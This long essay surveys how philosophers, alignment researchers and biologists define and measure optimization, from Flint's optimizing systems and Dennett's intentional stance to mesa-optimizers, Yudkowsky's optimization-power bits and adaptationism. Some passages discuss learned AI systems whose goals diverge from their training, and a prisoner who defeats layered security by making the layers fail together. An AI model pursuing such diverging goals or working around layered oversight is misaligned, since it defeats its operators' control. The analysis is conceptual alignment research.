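*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) drops the requirement that an optimizer perform a search and considers how a whole physical system changes over time. An *optimizing system* tends to move into a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called its basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a computer that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on the function (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, the next steps will bring it back towards √2. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. But the program recovers only if the new estimate is within the basin of attraction, the range of values that lead to √2. Flint writes that any first guess will do, but the code in the essay would converge to −√2 from a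 negative guess, since the function is equally low there, and would never settle from a very large one.

A ball in a valley is an optimizing system too, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. If we add a robot that moves the ball to the bottom, the system can cope with more disturbances, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. A tiny change to the robot's code might also make it carry the ball to the highest point. Flint calls this *retargetability*. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. The bottle cap isn't one either. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a spilled drop doesn't return.

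Flint concludes that "is X an optimizer?" doesn't always have an answer, and doesn't say whether the liver is one. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. But asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree has no separate part that does the optimizing either.

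The observer has to choose the system's boundaries, the target set and a period of time. For a tree in a sealed plot of ground, Flint takes the target to be a tree of maximum size. The plot will tend towards that for some decades, but eventually its energy will run out and everything in it will decay, so Flint suggests setting a time limit. The definition helps us predict what happens within the basin, for example that a tree will keep growing after someone cuts off a branch, but not what happens outside it.

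A critical review posted below *The ground of optimization* points out that mathematicians already call such a target set an attractor. The reviewer mainly objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Runaway global warming might well count as an optimizing system, but it can't do that, and it calls for very different precautions than an agent does.

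### Treating a thing as an agent

Alignment researchers use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief and desire to say when a system has a goal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways we predict what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it works as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this last way an intentional system.

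Dennett's intentional stance predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. It seems we could take this stance toward anything, even a lectern. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which fits the fact that it doesn't move. Dennett excludes the lectern because this interpretation predicts nothing we didn't already know. With a chess computer, the stance can narrow a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen, and there is often no other practical way to predict the next move.

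Dennett argues that although we are free to adopt the stance or not, how well it works is an objective fact that doesn't depend on the observer's ignorance. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the stance, but without it they would miss a real pattern. Suppose a woman answers the phone, learns that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. A listener can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn of the journey, including the braking that prevents a collision miles away.

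An observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system, and successful predictions support the attribution. For simple systems, many different attributions predict equally well. A thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment. If it could also recognize shivering people, buy fuel and work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, far fewer interpretations would fit. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, distinguishes more sharply between thermostats and animals. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals. These behaviours share a goal, but no single chemical explanation covers just them. A thermostat's behaviour has a single mechanical explanation, so describing its desires adds little.

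Recent papers dispute how objective these judgements can be. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that some goal fits any given system that turns inputs into outputs, and that telling meaningful goals from meaningless ones nearly always requires an arbitrary reference point. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also allows many ways of interpreting one system as an agent. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a measure of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this. He allowed that two interpretations might predict equally well. Once someone has specified a model, how well it fits is a matter of fact, but the facts don't determine how good the fit has to be before we call the system goal-directed.

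People use the stance on AI systems whether or not philosophers settle this. *Math for AI safety* (2026) observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The stance lets us predict that a system in an unfamiliar situation will do whatever serves its goals. This works only while the system is roughly rational. If it malfunctions, we have to predict its behavior from its design or its physics.

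### Selection and control

Demski thinks the word "optimizer" covers two different things. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he describes a *selection* process as one that can produce candidates, score them and try again, so that only the final choice counts. Gradient descent is an example, since a developer can throw away many bad versions of a network. A *control* process gets one attempt, and everything it does along the way counts. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies a single path and corrects its course as it goes.

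An observer can inspect the options and the scoring rule in a selection process, but in a control process has to decide what else might have happened, and perhaps what the objective is, because a controller need not represent one. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski notes that it leaves out systems such as plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings, though he doesn't call this a mistake.

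Search and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, because each move in a real game counts, but it picks its moves by searching through continuations in a model of the game. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make it powerful. One reader replied that people search only when they don't know enough control theory. Heating a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F doesn't require comparing heating schedules, because the best one is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough. Demski answered that search is most useful in games like chess, where the rules are perfectly known. Both are right about their examples, so a system that doesn't search isn't necessarily weak, since it may have a good formula instead.

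Another reader pointed out that a program can solve some optimization problems by algebra, as in the line-fitting example. Such a program compares no candidates, so its method probably doesn't count as a search. It also fits Flint's definition awkwardly, because it has no running estimate to disturb.

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* makes a similar distinction, between searching through objects directly and searching through a representation of them. Someone can choose a rock from a pile by comparing the rocks on a balance, or by weighing each one, entering the weights in a spreadsheet and searching the spreadsheet. Using the spreadsheet adds new sources of error, since the scale may drift or an entry may lead to the wrong rock. A controller that responds directly to its surroundings can often work well even if its designer's model of them was slightly wrong.

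### Seven cases

| Case | Internal search | Movement towards a target | Intentional stance | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolling into a valley | No | Yes, weakly | Barely; physics does as well | Neither |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Neither |
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with its room and heater | Yes, minimally | Control |
| Plant | No | Yes, with its surroundings | Yes, in simple ways | Control |
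| Guided missile | No, if it steers by formula | Yes, while the target is in range | Yes | Control |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents | Yes | Control that uses selection |
| Human being | Disputed | Yes, with their surroundings | Yes, the clearest case | Control that sometimes uses selection |

Some of the verdicts in the table are inferred from a writer's definition and don't appear in the original work. For example, Flint doesn't classify missiles or chess programs, and Dennett doesn't discuss bottle caps.

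The ball counts as an optimizing system because Flint's definition requires neither sensing nor choice. The missile may use a model of the world to track its target, but it doesn't meet the search definition if it calculates its course from a formula. Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work.

The chess program's classification is least stable under Flint's definition, because the system has to include the opponent. Against a beginner, the game moves towards a win for the program from a wide range of positions, even if someone removes one of its pawns. Against a much stronger player it doesn't, although the program runs the same code. Under the search definition, the program is an optimizer in both games.

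### Do people qualify?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* treats humans as optimizers and plants as non-optimizers. Plants follow rules that evolution selected in advance, while people can do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers. Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, replied that people clearly fail the paper's definition, because the brain settles most of a decision by rules of thumb and then usually considers three or four alternatives at most. Barnett also saw little reason to think that the brain compares these alternatives by an explicit objective function.

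Part of the disagreement is about how much of a person's behaviour has to fit the definition of an optimizer. Someone working out how to get out of debt does search through plans. One reply to Barnett describes three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans a breakout. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. The prison has five layers of security, each 90 percent reliable. If the layers fail independently, Carol has one chance in 100,000 of finding them all open. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make them fail together, so the guards should worry about him almost as much as about her.

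A system can therefore be dangerous even if it searches only some of the time. It is still doubtful whether people have an explicit objective function. We would learn Bob's goal from what he says and does, since nobody can point to a scoring rule in his brain. Barnett takes "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the information, and people's goals probably don't meet that standard. If a function stored in the connections between neurons is explicit enough, people may qualify, but then the word excludes very little. Hubinger told AXRP that people clearly search and plan at least sometimes, but he called them a "relatively non-central" example.

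### Reasons for looking inside

Hubinger gave two main reasons on the AXRP podcast for defining optimizers by their mechanism. One is that training favours some internal structures, such as simpler ones, over others, so researchers need to know what an optimizer looks like inside to estimate how likely training is to produce one.

His other reason is that two systems can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. Suppose a developer trains programs on small mazes that each have a green arrow at the exit. One program may learn to go to the exit and another to go to the arrow, and no test on those mazes will tell them apart. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, they will go to different places.

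Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and that researchers could say little about how networks work inside. Hubinger agreed and said he had no idea how many existing networks met his definition. But he thought behaviour in training left the important question open.

The maze example is a good reason to look inside a system, but a weaker reason to look for a search. The two programs differ in where they go, and either could get there without comparing any plans. Barnett describes a simple network trained in a setting where picking up keys usually leads to reward. The network moves towards a key when one is visible and otherwise follows the wall. It could keep collecting keys after they had stopped being useful, without doing any search.

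In a further defence, one of Hubinger's co-authors replied to Demski that a system that searches will still choose something that scores well on its objective when given a very different input, while a controller seems more likely to stop working altogether. The co-author had little confidence in this argument, because a controller might also behave coherently in a wide range of situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

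In another comment among the replies to Barnett, one of the paper's authors conceded more, and was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers and keep only the claim that a system's goals can differ from what its training rewarded. The intentional stance is enough to make sense of the remaining claim. But an engineer can't learn from it what to look for in the code, and behaviour in training can mislead, as it does in the maze.

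The co-author who answered Demski would have liked a definition based purely on behaviour, since "it is ultimately the behaviour that does the damage", but the team couldn't find one. Filan, who had hoped for a definition that people could check in a program's code, wrote in a later review that he knew of none.

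## Measuring optimization power

Researchers might still measure optimization by its results, even without a definition that people can check in a program's code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays helped start the field of AI alignment, proposed a way to do this in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a few weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure is in bits, and a high score means that an outcome at least that good would have been very unlikely by chance. The term "optimization power" has since become common in writing about AI, though writers often use it without giving a number.

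### The share of outcomes at least as good

Yudkowsky began with a Toyota Corolla, which consists of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Nearly every other arrangement of those atoms would be worse for a driver, and most would not be vehicles at all. To turn this into a measure, we list the possible outcomes, rank them by the preferences of whatever is doing the optimizing, and find the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the inverse of that share:

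optimization power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome scores 1 bit if half of the possibilities are at least as good, and each further bit halves that share. A one-in-1,048,576 outcome scores 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Because the score is a logarithm, scores for independent tasks can be added. A one-in-4 result on one task and a one-in-8 result on another make a one-in-32 result overall, which scores 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

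If some outcomes are more likely than others, the share becomes the probability of doing at least this well without optimization. The score therefore depends on a ranking and a baseline.

### Ten junctions on the way to the airport

In another essay, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive, but not which turns the friend will take. Suppose the trip has ten junctions, with a choice of left or right at each, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes ends at the airport. If an aimless driver is equally likely to take any route, reaching the airport scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Now suppose the road signs are good enough that one aimless driver in four would reach the airport. The score is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, although the friend took the same route.

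The right baseline is hard to identify. Yudkowsky can't use his own expectations, because he trusts his friend. If he is 95 percent sure that they will arrive, arriving scores only 0.07 bits. To get back to 10 bits, he has to ignore the driver's competence but keep everything else he knows about the city. The essay *Meaning and Agency* argues that this requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent, so the measure works better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

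Alex Altair, who has tried several times to make the measure precise, met the same difficulty in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), where it was unclear whether the baseline world should leave out the optimizer or include it doing nothing. One reader suggested replacing the optimizer's outputs with random signals. This would separate optimization from physical strength, so that paralysed people wouldn't score lower because they can't raise an arm. Altair replied that natural selection and forest fires have no clear outputs to replace, and that random signals can be destructive. Suppose a parked car with no driver has a 99 percent chance of staying undamaged for an hour, while a car with random controls has a chance of one in 1,024 because it tends to hit things. A driver who keeps the car undamaged scores about 0.01 bits against the first baseline and 10 bits against the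 second.

The score also depends on which outcomes the analyst counts. If the analyst considers a range of 32 whole degrees and treats each as equally likely, a thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees scores 5 bits. With a range of 1,024 degrees, the same thermostat scores 10 bits. An early critic of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score reflected the size of the problem space more than anything else.

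### Every outcome is best under some ranking

Each of the 1,024 destinations is best under some ranking, just as every decision is optimal for some objective. If the friend drives to a dead end, an observer who chooses the ranking afterwards can score the drive at 10 bits by ranking that dead end first, or at 0 bits by ranking it last. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in 2008, though he added that it didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

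Yudkowsky answered that a claim about preferences is justified only if it shortens our description of what happens. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times. Reporting the result takes 30 bits, one for each flip. Reporting that a hidden mind wanted that sequence saves nothing, because spelling out the sequence still takes 30 bits. If the same sequence then comes up nine more times, ten separate reports take 300 bits, while stating the preference once takes 30, plus a few to say that it keeps being satisfied. The preference ranking, constructed from the first sequence, now predicts the other nine.

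A faulty machine might repeat a sequence too, so Yudkowsky added that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without saying that it wants to. But if the police close a street, the friend will probably reach the airport by another route. We can predict this from the friend's goal, but not from a list of the usual turns.

In the discussion of *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, one contributor proposed considering only simple goals, which would exclude the goal of "doing exactly what it did". This helps, but how simple a goal is depends on the language we use to describe it.

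Even with a fair ranking, a high score may be poor evidence of an optimizer. Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes. A reader replied with a case in which any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence *against* an optimizer, although an outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 times. Judging the evidence requires knowing how likely the outcome is both with and without an optimizer.

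### Attempts at repair

A ranking shows which outcomes are better but not by how much. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Oldenziel used three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, to show how this can mislead. An action that guarantees the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. An action with an even chance of the best and the worst outcomes scores either log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, or 0 bits, for an average of 0.79. The gamble scores higher even though it is worth 2 on average and the safe action is worth 3.

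The obvious remedy is to use *utilities*, numbers that express how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. In 2012 Altair suggested dividing the rate at which expected utility rises by the current expected utility. But the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, like that of Celsius or Fahrenheit. A rise from 10 to 15 is a gain of 50%. If we add 90 to every utility, the agent's choices stay the same, but the rise is now from 100 to 105, a gain of only 5%. Altair replied that having no resources at all might count as a true zero. The proposal therefore takes the utility function, its zero point and the probabilities of outcomes as given.

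MacDermott and Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, tried measuring every utility from the worst outcome. They asked what fraction of the baseline's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose a coin flip would normally decide between outcomes worth 0 and 10. All the utility above the worst outcome comes from the better one, so achieving it scores 0 bits. If we add to the list a disaster worth −1,000 that can't happen, the score becomes 0.99 bits. MacDermott and Oldenziel rejected the measure because of this sensitivity. (They wrote that such a disaster could push the score as low as one likes, but here it pushes the score up, towards the 1 bit that Yudkowsky's measure would give.)

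They had hoped for something like Claude Shannon's theory of information, which made a vague idea exact and gave it a unit. In *Optimisation Measures* (2023) they wrote down six requirements. The score should:

- change smoothly;
- stay the same if someone multiplies every utility by a positive number;
- stay the same if someone adds a constant to every utility;
- be zero if expected utility doesn't change;
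- be higher for actions with higher expected utility;
- give a random mixture of two actions the average of their scores.

They then proved that any measure that meets all six is expected utility on an adjusted scale. Such a measure is consistent but adds nothing to what economists already had.

Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the last requirement. His measure is the size of the smallest disturbance to the baseline probabilities that would produce an equally good expected result, so an action that changes a great deal for little benefit scores low. It requires a baseline, a utility function and a way of measuring disturbance, and the last of these matters a lot. With the formula as published, a driver who is certain to reach the airport has an infinite score. If we swap the two sets of probabilities in the formula, the score is 10 bits again.

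One reader questioned the requirements. Someone who wants money could take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it must score higher under the requirements, even though the robbery may be harder to carry out. The reply was that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. Both views are reasonable, but one is about how hard a result is to get and the other is about how much someone wants it. MacDermott and Oldenziel themselves wondered whether the search for a formula should have begun with a clear use for it.

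Altair went back to rankings in *Introduction to optimization* (2023), which scores single states with Yudkowsky's formula and compares them by subtracting their scores. For three coin flips ranked by the number of heads, one head scores 0.19 bits, two heads score 1 and three heads score 3, so going from one head to two is a gain of 0.81 bits. Altair treats the ranking and the baseline as inputs, and accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose the baseline. A companion draft, *The optimization toolbox* (2023), also subtracts the average gain the system would make if it started elsewhere. It uses "optimization power" only for bits per unit of time, so a half-hour drive that achieves 10 bits of optimization has a power of 20 bits an hour.

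Measuring optimization power requires choosing when to assess the outcome. An investor may be poorer after one year and richer after ten. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) lists the time horizon among several things that a ranking of outcomes leaves open. It also notes that a ranking alone can't settle choices between uncertain outcomes. For example, one agent might have an even chance of the best and third-best outcomes, while another gets the second-best 99 percent of the time and the fourth-best otherwise. To say which did better, we need to know how much better each outcome is than the next.

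*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a later measure that makes this dependence explicit. It calculates how goal-directed a system is with respect to either a utility function the analyst already knows or a set of candidate functions.

### Power, effort and pressure

Many writers use "optimization power" as though optimization were a substance that a system can hold and use up. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker asks how much extra optimization power "you need to use" to make an advanced AI friendly, after having "put in" enough to build it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relates how fast an AI improves to the optimization power applied to improving it and to its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a reader who had looked up every reference in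 the book's index found no definition that didn't depend on equally vague terms.

Yudkowsky's bits measure the result of a search, not the time, money or computation put into it. Suppose one person looks for a name in an unsorted list of 1,024, and another looks for it in the same list sorted alphabetically. The first may have to read every entry, while the second can halve the list with each look and needs about ten looks. Both score 10 bits because both find one name in 1,024. Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, and he called evolution stupid by human standards because it uses so much time and material.

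"Optimization pressure" usually refers to effort or to how selective a process is. The term can have a clear meaning. For example, an employer who hires the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants has applied about 10 bits of selection by test score, compared with hiring at random. Selection by ability is weaker. In the earlier example, where luck and ability contributed equally to the scores, the top scorer's expected ability was 2.3 standard deviations above average. About 11 applicants in 1,000 are at least that able, so the same choice amounts to about 6.5 bits of selection by ability. Saying only that the employer applied "a lot of pressure" doesn't distinguish between the two measurements.

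Treating optimization power as a substance also suggests that it belongs to one thing. A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but perhaps only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimization *processes*, since producing a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. The bits measure what the person and the surroundings achieve together, and the formula doesn't separate their contributions.

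### Which conclusions survive

The argument that an AI system will get its way against its operators because it has more optimization power depends on how that power was measured. The premise might be that the system reaches states that rank high by its preferences and that it would rarely reach by making random moves. A chess program satisfies this premise on the board, but its operator can still switch it off. The conclusion follows only if the ranking covers the conflict between the system and its operators, and if the evidence comes from situations in which people tried to stop the system.

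Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. Twenty bits at chess and twenty bits at designing drugs refer to different rankings and baselines, and achieving the first doesn't guarantee the second. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if a search method does better than others on one class of problems, it must do worse on another. Their result covers all possible problems, and real ones may have enough in common for one method to do well on most of them. But someone who claims that a system is a powerful optimizer in general needs to say which problems they mean.

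Other inferences are reliable. If we named the airport as a driver's destination beforehand, and the driver has reached it from many starting points and despite closed roads, we can expect the driver to get there next time. Yudkowsky similarly found it easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue would win than to predict its moves. To make these predictions, we need a ranking of outcomes and a record of success under similar conditions, but not an exact number of bits.

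In its defence, the measure was never meant for exact use. Yudkowsky said that we can't calculate optimization power for most real problems, any more than we can do perfect Bayesian reasoning, but that both give us an ideal to approximate. Rough estimates can still be useful because the score is logarithmic, so getting the baseline wrong by a factor of a thousand changes it by only about 10 bits. That would cancel the friend's whole score, but it would barely affect the comparison between a Corolla and a random heap of atoms. The logarithm doesn't help settle whether the baseline should be random atoms or a world that already has car factories.

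Stuart Armstrong, who had criticized the measure in detail, still thought optimization power was a good informal concept, and a better one than intelligence, as long as nobody took it too literally. One advantage is its focus on consequences. If a machine can reliably bring about outcomes that would otherwise be very unlikely, its operators need to know which outcomes those are, even if people disagree about whether a machine that follows a program is "really" intelligent.

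## Whether natural selection optimizes anything

The obvious way to rank the outcomes of natural selection is by *fitness*, roughly the number of surviving offspring an organism leaves. Organisms vary, they pass on some of their differences, and the differences that help them leave more offspring become more common. Over many generations, this has produced eyes, wings and other structures that look designed. Biologists have argued for decades about how close such structures come to the best possible and whether selection maximizes any quantity.

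### Spandrels and stories

Gould and Lewontin (1979) began their attack on optimality in biology, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, with the dome of St Mark's in Venice. The dome rests on four rounded arches, and any dome built this way leaves four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where the arches meet at right angles. The artists used these existing spaces for mosaics of the four evangelists, which fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them.

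Gould and Lewontin thought biologists often made the mistake of dividing an organism into traits and explaining each one as the best design for some purpose. If a trait looks less than ideal, these biologists explain it as a trade-off that makes the whole organism as good as possible. Gould and Lewontin compared this habit to the reasoning of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles. Even the division into traits can mislead. The chin, for example, results from the way two growing regions of the jaw interact, so it may be a mistake to ask what it is for.

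Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists replaced failed explanations too easily. David Barash had put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds while the real male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the model and their mates before the eggs were laid, but did so much less afterwards. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still reduce the number of offspring they father. But the males may simply have learned that the model was a dummy, and Barash could have checked by showing some males the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement mates must be scarce in that species, and said both results were consistent with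 evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what good a theory is if no careful study can count against it.

"The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm" lists several alternatives to explaining each trait as an optimal adaptation. In a small population, chance can make a gene common or eliminate it, through *genetic drift*. Even a useful mutation usually disappears while it is rare. One that raises fitness by 1 percent has only about a 2 percent chance of becoming established. A trait may also be a by-product of selection on something else, as the tiny arms of *Tyrannosaurus* may be a side effect of growth that enlarged its head and hind legs. Which of several adaptive solutions evolves may also depend on history. West Indian land snails on windy coasts have evolved thick, white, squat shells by at least twelve combinations of growth patterns, and there may be no adaptive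 reason why one island has one combination and not another.

Selection can also proceed without improving anything. Suppose a mutation doubles the number of eggs an animal lays, but food limits how many young survive. The mutation will spread, because its carriers produce more of the young that compete for the food. Once every animal has it, each lays twice as many eggs but leaves the same number of surviving offspring as before.

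Gould and Lewontin agreed that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould later said they were criticizing the belief that selection is responsible for everything about the form of organisms. Their examples are good evidence that biologists had accepted some explanations without testing them, but weaker evidence about how many traits are by-products, because Gould and Lewontin picked the examples to make a point.

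### Why a bird lays four eggs

The biologist John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1978 and again with Geoffrey Parker in 1990. They held that such a model tests biologists' beliefs about an animal's constraints and what raises its fitness. Biologists who use the model assume that selection has found a good solution and do not try to prove it.

Suppose a biologist wants to know why a certain bird lays four eggs. In a larger brood each chick gets less food and is less likely to survive. These figures are invented:

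| Eggs | Chance that each chick survives | Surviving chicks | Total if each egg costs the mother 0.4 later offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85% | 2.55 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 70% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 55% | 3.3 | 0.9 |

If only this year's chicks count, the bird should lay five eggs. The biologist sees that it lays four and asks what the model left out. Perhaps a large brood wears the mother out, and she raises fewer chicks in later years. If each egg reduces her later offspring by 0.4, laying four is best.

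This looks like the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticized, since the biologist has replaced a failed adaptive explanation with a new one. Any loss of later offspring between 0.3 and 0.65 would have made four the best number, so the fit alone is poor evidence for the new model. But the biologist can test the model by adding eggs to some nests, removing them from others and counting the mothers' later offspring. If the loss turns out to be 0.1, the best number is five again and the second model has failed too.

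Each model is therefore falsifiable, but the failure of a single model can't refute the background assumption that birds do about as well as they can, because the biologist can always look for another disadvantage that the model left out. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, accepts this and calls adaptationism a research method rather than a hypothesis. In his view, observation easily refutes the claim that organisms are perfectly optimal, but a large gap between a model and an animal usually means that biologists have missed something about the animal. He thinks the complaint that organisms may be badly adapted is correct but useless unless it leads to specific predictions.

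Some of the alternatives do lead to predictions. For example, biologists can test the by-product explanation of the *Tyrannosaurus* arms by comparing how body parts scale with one another in related animals. Biologists also need some reason to expect a method to succeed. According to *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith 2001), Maynard Smith always denied that optimality models require nature to optimize, but he accepted that they would be useless if organisms were not well suited to surviving and reproducing.

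### Three claims with one name

Godfrey-Smith thinks the dispute has lasted partly because people use "adaptationism" for three claims:

- *Empirical* adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and common and faces few constraints, so that biologists can largely predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone.
- *Explanatory* adaptationism is the claim that apparent design is the big question in biology and selection is the big answer.
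- *Methodological* adaptationism is the advice to study organisms by looking for adaptation and good design.

None of these implies another. The geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most genetic variation at the molecular level comes from mutation and drift. This seriously challenges the empirical claim, but Richard Dawkins, the best-known explanatory adaptationist, could accept it, since nobody thinks that drift produced the eye. If selection accounted for only 1 percent of genetic change, that 1 percent could still include everything that looks designed. Gould and Lewontin's criticisms apply to the empirical claim and to the method, but barely to the explanatory claim.

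No single trait can settle the empirical claim, but it can be tested across many traits. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models and the test of adaptationism*, proposed comparing a model that includes only selection with one that adds drift, mutation and other factors. If the simpler model predicts nearly as well for most traits, the result supports empirical adaptationism. Critics replied that this test is biased because it never tries a model with only drift, which might predict just as well. Godfrey-Smith therefore suggests comparing models of similar complexity, some built around selection and others around something else. Biologists can also compare species. If a trait in one species resembles that of distant relatives that live the same way more than that of close relatives that live differently, selection has outweighed the effect of ancestry on that trait.

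No experiment of this kind could show that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain. Godfrey-Smith points out that toenails have an evolutionary history just as eyes do, and that finding eyes more interesting is a fact about us. Dawkins and Dennett reply that explaining design without a designer changed our whole view of the world. That is a good reason for philosophers to care about selection, but it doesn't give selection any more influence over how organisms evolve.

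In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick argues that the other two claims depend on the explanatory one. One example, taken from the philosopher Tim Lewens, is an animal that runs on its hind legs. Long hind legs make it faster and long forelimbs get in its way, but its growth pattern lengthens or shortens all four limbs together. Suppose selection leaves it with four long limbs. This is the best result if the only options are four long limbs or four short ones, but not if they include long hind legs with short forelimbs. Novick thinks that someone who uses the growth pattern to limit the options, and then says that selection explains the limbs, has already decided that adaptation is the question that matters.

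Novick's wider conclusion depends partly on a definition that counts a view as adaptationist only if it excludes rivals such as structuralism, which explains form by the rules of growth. The biologist with the egg model does not need to hold such a strong view, and *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* also distinguishes using such models from accepting adaptationism.

### When selection lowers the average

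Even when selection is the only force at work, it need not raise average fitness. Suppose animals meet in random pairs and each inherits a tendency either to cooperate or to defect. Two cooperators have 3 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 5 and the cooperator has none. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a share p of the population cooperates, the average payoffs are:

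cooperators: 3p

defectors: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

whole population: 1 + 3p − p²

Suppose individuals meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are their fitness. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, defectors average 1 + p more than cooperators, so they spread whatever the mix. Average fitness is 3 when everyone cooperates, 2.25 when half do, and 1 when nobody does, so selection takes the population to the lowest average possible.

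Selection still maximizes something when defection spreads through a population of cooperators. Metz (2008) showed that selection simply maximizes a standard measure of reproductive success, such as growth rate, only if the possible traits rank in the same order in every environment the population might create. This condition holds here because defection beats cooperation in every mix of the two. The trait that spreads is the one that does best against any fixed set of opponents, but its spread leaves everyone facing worse opponents. The condition fails in a population that plays rock-paper-scissors. Rock spreads when scissors are common, then paper displaces rock and scissors displace paper, so no fixed ranking of the three predicts which will spread.

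Inheritance can also keep the fittest type from taking over. People inherit one copy of a haemoglobin gene from each parent. Where malaria is common, people with one ordinary copy (A) and one sickle-cell copy (S) do best, because they resist malaria without the severe anaemia that two S copies cause. Suppose the fitness of AA is 0.9, of AS 1 and of SS 0.2. A population of only AS people would have an average fitness of 1, but it couldn't last, because on average a quarter of their children would be AA and a quarter SS.

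Selection instead brings the population to a point where one copy in nine is S. There, A and S copies do equally well on average, so neither spreads further. About 20 percent of newborns are AS, 79 percent AA and 1 percent SS, and average fitness is 0.91. With random mating, no other proportion of A to S copies gives a higher average. Selection has therefore maximized average fitness over the possible proportions of A and S copies, but not over all possible mixtures of AA, AS and SS people.

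### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Biologists often take it to mean that average fitness rises at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness because of their genes. A variance can't be negative, so on this reading average fitness could never fall. According to Gardner, biologists first accepted this uncritically, then rejected the theorem decades later when simple models showed average fitness falling.

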